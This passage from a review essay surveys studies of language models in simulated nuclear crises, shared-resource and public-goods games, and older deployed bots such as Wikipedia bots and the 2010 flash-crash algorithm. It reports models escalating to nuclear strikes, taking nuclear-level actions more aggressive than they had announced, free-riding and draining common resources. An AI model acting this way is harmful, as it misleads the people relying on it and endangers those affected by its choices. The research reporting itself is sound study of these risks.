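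Rivera and colleagues used no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts, divided them into 48 teams and gave them a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then decided how to respond after it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, and each model wrote the discussion of a whole team of advisers.

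GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more restrained than the experts in some choices and more aggressive in others. They were more likely to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon select targets.

The models' simulated advisers agreed with each other unrealistically often. Describing all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they decided. The president's orders were, in descending priority, to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Including these orders in the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

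### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer and more dangerous game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal announcing what it intended to do and a private action, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choices until the turn was over. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each step but not its number. Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming an action one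 to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. All-out strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

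| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games at tactical-strike level or above | Games at city-threat level or above | Games at all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons, though even a much lower share would be alarming. It covers every step from a limited strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are only threats against cities. Claude once chose such a threat, reasoning that it stayed "below actual nuclear use", but the choice would still count as tactical use. Accidents could also turn a nuclear threat into a strike. Payne mentions only three games in which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon,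 so correcting for threats would probably lower the figure only slightly.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Without a deadline, it mostly promised restraint and kept its word, and its opponents took advantage. When it was losing and the game was about to end, it escalated. On the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then chose a tactical strike and won.

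No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing, although eight of the 30 steps were some form of these, from a symbolic concession to surrender. Losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. The models' unreliable signals may be part of the reason, as the bargaining model would lead us to expect. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at nuclear levels most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. In two games with deadlines, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 carried out a nuclear attack.

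### What the rules rewarded

These games gave the models strong reasons to escalate. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that chose the higher step, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps. A side that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent launched a full assault would lose territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. Every game had a winner, including those that reached all-out nuclear war.

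A real government choosing between conceding and nuclear war has to consider the destruction of its own cities, but in Payne's game conceding was often the worse move. The finding that no model backed down is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would behave if both sides stood to lose everything.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, backing down would cause allies to defect. According to another, the enemy was preparing a massive first strike and "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out war in that scenario, which was roughly what the briefing recommended. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from that of the story, because the scenarios with deadlines were also the ones that mentioned first strikes and the overthrow of the government. But he also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds, when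 the first-strike scenario had no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

The models were also playing characters. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, with a style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini later used almost the same words to explain its own conduct. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a good reason to think the models really differ, but it doesn't show how much less aggressive all three would have been with calmer characters. Wording can have a large effect. GPT-4o attacked its starving neighbour far less often once Masumori and Ikegami told it that it was playing a game.

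Still, the rules did not force the models to escalate. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in a dispute over an alliance, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even though one slowly lost territory throughout. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne suggests that they escalated quickly because each treated the other's threats as credible, whereas deterrence theory predicts that credible threats make both sides more careful.

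GPT-5.2's restraint worked only against a copy of itself. When there was no deadline, it lost all four games against the other two models. A defence ministry that chose its adviser by results in games like these would pick Claude for a long crisis and GPT-5.2 for a short one, in both cases the model that had escalated successfully.

### Asking the same nuclear question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent or a score. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, each ending in one decision for one state. The researchers varied the state and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons,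 but models may still influence the advice those humans get.

In 76 of the scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 2% of its answers.

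That figure is compatible with nuclear strikes in 95% of Payne's games because the two figures count different things. An average game in Payne's tournament had almost 16 turns and about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of such games would include at least one. Across the tournament, Payne counts 28 choices at the tactical level or above before the last turn of a game, less than 5% of all choices made before that point. A small chance per decision becomes a large one over a long crisis, and the same would be true of a real adviser that people consulted every day.

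The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Greater consistency did not always mean greater restraint. Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended no escalation most often but also recommended nuclear use most often.

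The country the models advised affected their choices more than added pressure did. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their actual policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack, and the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

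### Cooperation on arms control

In another 25 scenarios, the models decided whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. This is a more direct test of the claim that machines would cooperate well. GLM refused to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%. Even the most cooperative models, ERNIE and GPT-5.2, agreed only 59% and 56% of the time. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven.

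However, the models could only answer yes or no. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing cooperation on certain conditions. This is reasonable, and similar to the behavior of the programs that cooperate only with a partner that will do the same. Many of the refusals in the main test may have been objections to the terms offered.

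The same check affected the escalation results less. The models rejected the listed options in 19% of the repeated escalation answers, mostly to combine them or attach conditions to them.

When asked whether a state should build its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in at least 99% of its answers. This is the most peaceful result in any of these studies, though it may show only that the models have learned a very widely held view.

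### Reducing escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They rebuilt Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version of the neutral scenario ten times.

One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. The table shows how much each change reduced the average escalation score from its original 6.37.

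| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Request to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. Giving it knowledge about escalation had much less effect than telling it what to think about before it acted.

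Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging but do not support so broad a conclusion. They tested one small model, and even with the best instructions the score rose over the 14 days, reaching 6.5 on the last day compared with 11.1 without them. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a government might drop an instruction that prevented conflict if it seemed to put the country at a disadvantage. Presumably, a one-sentence instruction could also make a model more aggressive.

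Lowering a model's temperature doesn't make its advice reliable. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise the president, in their own words, in a crisis over Taiwan. The advice from all five differed substantially in meaning from one run to the next. The researchers then set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than randomness had. A staff officer could therefore get a different recommendation by phrasing the same request differently, and would have no reason to suspect that the phrasing mattered.

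### Compared with whom?

Testing whether machines would be more peaceful than humans requires human players for comparison, and only Lamparth and colleagues had them. Their result was mixed. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the models were also more inclined to hold fire. The models they tested are now old, and their game had no nuclear options.

Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models in their study. They suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing, which analyses how wars start more than how countries avoid them, but they did not test this. Nobody has run Payne's 21 games with human players. Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but they had real cities to lose. A human player who could win the game by firing and lose nothing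 might fire too.

The experiments cannot show whether humans or machines are more peaceful, but they are evidence against the idea that machines are peaceful by nature. If machines were, a model's restraint should survive a change of circumstances. GPT-5.2 was patient in one setting and used nuclear weapons in another, with the same training and the same forces. The models' stated reasons for attacking also included lost territory, damaged credibility and closing opportunities, which a machine can have as reasons without any inherited aggression.

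The results are also a poor fit for the idea that the models have a stable preference for war. A model with that preference should favour force whatever the question, but the same models that threatened nuclear strikes were almost unanimous in advising states not to build nuclear weapons, and they often changed their answers when asked again. A better test would be a crisis in which a model can choose to fight but gains no advantage from it. Rivera's neutral scenario comes closest, although some of its countries had conflicting aims. In that scenario, non-nuclear violence made up 2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's.

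## Language models sharing money and common resources

In a military crisis, one side can gain by making the other lose. Agents that share a fishery or a power reserve are not opponents in this way, and over a long enough period they all do better if the resource lasts, but they can still deplete it if each takes slightly too much.

Fisheries economists usually describe a renewable stock with the logistic rule, under which a stock of size S grows each round by

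rS(1 − S/K)

where K is the most that the surroundings can support and r is the growth rate when the stock is small. Growth is slow when few fish remain to breed, and slow again when the water is crowded. It peaks at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. If K is 100 and r is 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is therefore 10 a round, at a stock of 50.

Four agents that start with a stock of 50 can take 2.5 each forever. If each takes 3 instead, the stock changes like this:

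| Round | Stock at start | Growth | Total taken | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 9.9 | 12 | 43.9 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 9.9 | 12 | 41.8 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 9.7 | 12 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 8.1 | 12 | 24.1 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12 | 6.4 |

The agents take the last 8.8 units in round 14. The early losses are easy to overlook because the stock shrinks by only 2 in the first round, compared with more than 7 in the thirteenth. Going back to 2.5 each after round 5 would not save the stock, because a stock of 39.5 grows by less than 10. The agents would have to take less than 2.5 each for a while.

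Overuse also yields a higher total than restraint for many rounds. The four agents collect about 165 units before the stock runs out, and a group that took 10 units a round would not overtake them until round 17. An agent that looks only a dozen rounds ahead, or copies whoever has earned most so far, will overuse the stock.

### GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of a simpler stock, in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model (self-play) fished a lake whose stock doubled every month, like the pond described earlier, so each could safely take 10 tons a month. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and could discuss it. A run succeeded if the stock lasted 12 months. The researchers also tested versions with sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, and ran each version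 five times per model.

The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, but most of the models never succeeded. Several, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month every time. In those runs, each agent ended with 20 units, when it could have had 120 if the agents had held back for a year.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the models did this badly because they failed to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Greed is a poor explanation, because the agents themselves lost most of what they could have earned. When the researchers asked the models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. The models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer.

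Adding one sentence lengthened survival by four months on average. The sentence told each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The researchers describe it as a prompt for "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit as a number, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

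Cooperation was also fragile. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then a smaller one after the others talked to it.

### A shared energy reserve

These models are now old, and newer ones can certainly do the arithmetic of a lake whose stock doubles. *Draining the Energy Commons* tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 on a stock that grows logistically. Four copies of the same model each ran a household that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. After using its own production, each household was still 2.75 kilowatt-hours short each night, or 11 for the group. It could cover the shortfall by drawing on a shared reserve that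 held up to 60 kilowatt-hours, switching off some appliances, or buying power from the grid.

The agents could see the state of the reserve and how much it would regrow, but they could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Their instructions were to keep their own electricity service going throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce what was available to everyone later, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate.

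The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew. The table shows how far the reserve was below the level at which it regrows fastest, averaged over 24 rounds.

| Model | Regrows up to 13.75 a round | Up to 11 | Up to 10 | Up to 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace what the group needed, and overdrew it when it could not. In the scarcest of these conditions, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs, although the group was short by less than half a kilowatt-hour per household per night. GPT's agents asked for only 4% more than the maximum regrowth during the first 12 rounds, but they still emptied the reserve in all ten runs.

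The researchers then calculated what a purely self-interested player would do. A player that valued service in each round at 95% of service in the round before would preserve the reserve in every condition. At 90%, it would drain the reserve about as badly as the models did. A round loses half its weight when it is about 14 rounds away at 95%, and about seven rounds away at 90%. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the damage, since a more patient selfish player would have avoided it.

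This comparison does not reveal how the models reason, so the pattern could come from impatience, poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows. The agents' instructions to limit how much they switched off may also have contributed, because switching things off was one of the main ways to save the reserve. The damage was still small when the runs ended. Even in the scarcest condition, grid power covered only about 2% to 4% of all night-time demand. But almost all of that came in the second half of the run, and an empty reserve does not regrow by itself.

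When the researchers raised the reasoning effort in the scarcest condition, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

### Paying to avoid a disaster

Some common goods, such as flood walls, depend on what people contribute. Huynh, Pham and colleagues studied this kind of problem in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), using 3,950 games with five models. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose their remaining units with a probability *p* that they know in advance.

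If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of loss, for an average of 40(1 − *p*). Paying is therefore better for the group only if *p* is above one half. At a risk of 10%, players keep an average of 36 each if nobody pays, compared with 20 if they meet the target. At zero risk, paying has no benefit.

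The table shows what happened when six copies of one model played each other. The last two columns cover all risk levels from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Average paid at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
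| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk. Grok's groups always reached the target but kept paying long afterward, wasting most of their money. Their success rate alone would make Grok look like a perfect cooperator.

Huynh and colleagues report that in the original human experiment, which had the same rules, groups reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%. Several of the models contributed more reliably than people but responded much less to the size of the risk. Extreme caution could explain why a model contributes at a risk of 10%, but neither caution nor kindness can explain contributing at zero risk, because the money then helps nobody.

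The wording of the prompt partly explains this behavior. In the standard version, the pool was a "climate account" and the group "must" reach the target. Removing this language made little difference to most models. But when the researchers also told each player that only its own final cash mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Both still paid a full share at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna roughly followed the theory's recommendation with this prompt, paying 7.7 at a risk of 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

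When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified correctly whether paying or keeping the money gave the higher average payoff. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments in the game hardly did. A developer who checks an agent's understanding by asking it questions may therefore learn little about how it will act.

Mixed groups could also fail because one member paid slightly too little. Qwen usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If the other five players each pay exactly 20, the group collects 118, two units short of the target, and everyone can lose their savings. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Claude agents did better when grouped with a Qwen agent because they tended to pay slightly more than needed.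 A rule that works perfectly among identical agents may therefore fail when a different model joins, and paying a little extra can protect against this.

### Public goods and the effect of reasoning

A selfish player has a reason to contribute in the collective-risk game when its contribution decides whether the group succeeds, but it has no such reason in an ordinary public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play the ordinary game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common project, which multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven belong to one group, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

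In every round, the agents chose between two groups. In one, members received 20 extra tokens that they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

The table shows the average contributions and the share of choices the researchers counted as free-riding, which meant contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

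| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

In the human experiment on which the researchers based their game, people contributed 18.3 on average. Llama matched that average, and every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. Explaining its choices, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff because there was no means of enforcement.

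Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating, but their figures support a narrower claim. Free-riding was common in o1-mini and in two models that the researchers ran only once. If reasoning itself caused the selfishness, o3-mini should have given less as its reasoning effort increased, but it gave more, though its high-effort run was unstable. The reasoning models were also trained differently from the others, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of thinking for longer. Together with Gemini's improvement on the energy reserve, these results suggest that reasoning helps a model see which behavior a situation rewards, whether that is free-riding in a one-off public goods problem or restraint with a stock that the agents will need again.

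Repetition can make holding back the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B, the two agents that share a computer, meet repeatedly, and B holds back until A grabs, after which B always grabs. A gets 3 a round if it holds back, or 5 once and 1 a round afterwards if it grabs. If the probability of another round is *q*, A's expected total is 3/(1 − *q*) from holding back and 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*) from grabbing, so holding back is better if *q* is above one half.

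In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against classic strategies. Huynh and colleagues report that the models had recognisably different styles of play, or "strategic fingerprints". They also cite evidence that repeated play sustains less cooperation when the players are not alike.

### Groups of hundreds

All these groups had seven members or fewer, while a popular online service may have thousands of agents as users. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups with little computation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, so no model had to run during play. This produced 9,216 programs for three games: a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool resource game. Half of the programs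 came from instructions with a word such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half from instructions with one such as "selfish" or "opportunistic".

In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's programs cooperated 67% of the time when the instructions were prosocial and 9% when they were selfish. These figures are averages over every possible course of a short four-player game.

Group size also affected how well Gemini's programs managed the common-pool resource. They did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of prosocial and selfish programs. In groups of 64, even when every program was prosocial, welfare was only halfway between the worst and best possible results. Claude's and GPT's prosocial programs did well at every group size.

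The researchers also simulated 512 users who could switch to the model and attitude of someone who was earning more. In groups of four, users ended up with 57% to 91% of the possible welfare, depending on the game. In groups of 64, they ended up with 4% to 23%, and at least four in five had chosen selfish agents. Larger groups did worse partly because the public goods game doubled each contribution and split it equally, so an agent that gave one unit got half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

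These agents were anonymous and could not communicate, and their users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning about what happens without rules, not as a forecast.

### What restores cooperation

In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the term "tragedy of the commons" for the ruin of shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that such ruin is avoidable. *Draining the Energy Commons* and *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) summarise her finding that many communities have preserved fisheries, pastures and forests through rules that users help to make, monitoring, and penalties that start small and increase with repeated offences.

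Most of the failures above happened without these arrangements. The households on the energy reserve could not talk, agree on a limit or find out who had taken too much. In the public goods game, the agents received new labels every round, so none could build a reputation. A human village under the same restrictions would probably struggle too.

Communication is the easiest of these to add. In GovSim, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. When they could talk, most conversations ended with an agreement to use no more than the sustainable amount.

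But communication can help agents preserve a shared resource without reducing conflict. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5-mini built industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere was exhausted, every agent died. When agents could announce whom they planned to attack, the share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 40% to 7%. The number of attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

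A record of past conduct also helped, as Ostrom's emphasis on monitoring would suggest. Among the runs with announcements, 13% ended in extinction when agents could not see whether their neighbours had previously kept their word, and none did when they could. Machines may have an advantage in monitoring, since a computer system can log every withdrawal with almost no effort, while a fishing village has to watch its boats.

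Gupta and colleagues compared two ways for agents to coordinate on a shared fishery that they did not fully understand. Agents could see how their peers had fared and learn from the successful ones, or they could propose rules and vote on one for the whole group. With neither method, groups lasted an average of 16 rounds out of a possible 50. Learning from successful peers alone raised this only to about 18. Voting alone raised it to 27, and to 38 among agents that began with selfish attitudes. The logistic example would lead one to expect imitation to help little, since agents that overuse a stock do best for many rounds. Voting did not work for every model, and groups of GPT-4o agents lasted only 17 rounds with voting alone.

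Language models can also take too little from a shared resource. When fish were plentiful, some groups of smaller models that began with altruistic attitudes caught so little that agents starved.

The evidence on sanctions is weaker. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed faster after they switched off punishment, but they used simple rule-following agents, and their comparison of voting and imitation did not test punishment separately. The power to punish is evidently not enough to ensure high contributions, since o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group with sanctions in the public goods game but contributed only 11 of 20 tokens.

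Models also enforce cooperation differently from people. In the human version of the public goods game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four. Rewarding therefore wastes fewer tokens if it works, but it may do little to stop an agent that gains more by taking than others are willing to give it.

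Punishing others reduces an agent's own payoff, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. A binding contract avoids this problem. If the four agents sharing the logistic stock signed a contract that automatically deducted 1 unit from anyone who took more than 2.5, an agent that took 3 would keep only 2. None of the experiments above included such contracts. Enforcing them would require someone to control access to the stock, which is easy for a computing cluster but hard for an ocean.

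The sanctions Elinor Ostrom studied worked on people who had to live with the consequences. A fine deters an AI agent only if its instructions or training lead it to avoid losing money. Otherwise the penalty has to fall on the owner, who can change the agent's instructions or replace it.

### The model and its circumstances

Cooperation depends partly on which model is used. Llama gave more than three times as much as o1-mini under identical rules in the public goods game. When fish were plentiful in Gupta and colleagues' fishery, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, while the share of agents that began with altruistic attitudes accounted for only 2%. When fish were scarce, the choice of model accounted for only 6%.

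Circumstances often mattered more than the choice of model. The same three models preserved the energy reserve or emptied it depending on how fast it regrew. When Huynh and colleagues grouped a model with five partners that followed a fixed rule, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what four of the five models paid. One sentence about cash stopped Claude and Gemini from paying when the risk was zero, and a one-word difference in the instructions determined whether programs usually cooperated or almost never did.

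The claim that AI systems would share resources better than people is therefore too general to be true or false. Several models contributed as much as people or more, and some did so even when it was pointless. They mainly lacked the ability to adjust, by giving up a little when a stock became scarce or by leaving a margin for an unreliable partner. Human communities that preserved their commons relied on limits, records and penalties rather than on unusually generous members, and the people who deploy AI agents will probably have to supply these themselves.

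## What deployed bots and agents have done

Volunteers run programs called bots on Wikipedia to do repetitive work such as repairing links, and the site has restricted and monitored these bots since the 2000s. On the English-language edition, a committee called the Bot Approvals Group must approve a bot's task before the bot may edit articles. The site logs every edit, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

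Some Wikipedia bots undid each other's work for years. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. They counted reverts, in which an editor undoes someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, compared with an average of 3 times for humans. Bots make far more edits than people, and a smaller share of those edits are reverts, so the higher count doesn't mean that bots are more prone to conflict. But exchanges between bots went back and forth more evenly than those between people and often lasted longer, typically with about a month between reverts.

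Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, describe how such a loop works. A program called Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians every day and wrote each link in a long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened links of that kind, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next update. The loop ran from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, until somebody noticed and the developer fixed it. Each bot worked as programmed, and the developers had no fundamental disagreement.

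But loops like this were rare. Geiger and Halfaker examined about 562,000 reverts between bots in seven language editions and found that 94% drew no revert in return. Almost 96% were routine repairs to links and redirects. For example, when people renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, a bot updated the pages that pointed to it. When people later restored the old name, another bot changed those pages back, and the database recorded a revert. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts, and more likely about 0.5%.

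Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they had some interest in a reassuring answer. Their lower estimate leaves out exchanges with more than 180 days between reverts, so it could miss some slow fights. But they published their code and samples of the edits, and their examples show convincingly that a revert is a poor measure of conflict.

Luciano Floridi, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, said in an interview published by the University of Sydney that even good mechanisms don't ensure a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration. Wikipedia had such rules, and they probably explain why most loops stayed small. The rules could not prevent every loop, because a task that is harmless when the committee approves it can clash with what another bot does later.

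### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered in well under an hour. The official report on this "flash crash", *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), was written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. It traces the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

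This rule works well when heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but few did that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. Each resale added to the volume, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this process as positive feedback.

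The strength of the feedback depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose everyone else trades a volume of B per minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. The volume in minute *t* is then

V(*t*) = B + 0.09*k*V(*t* − 1)

If *k* is 1, volume levels off at about 1.1B. If *k* is 5, it levels off at about 1.8B, and the program sells about 65% faster than it would without the resales. If *k* is 12, volume never levels off, because each minute's volume is more than 8% higher than the previous minute's. The real market was more complicated, but the example shows how a cautious-looking figure of 9% can be dangerous.

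The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to the official findings excerpted in Mother Jones (2010), and the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The price began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Nobody had programmed a computer to cause the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports the regulators' conclusion that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large sale. The regulators' account may be incomplete, since US authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

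### High prices without an agreement

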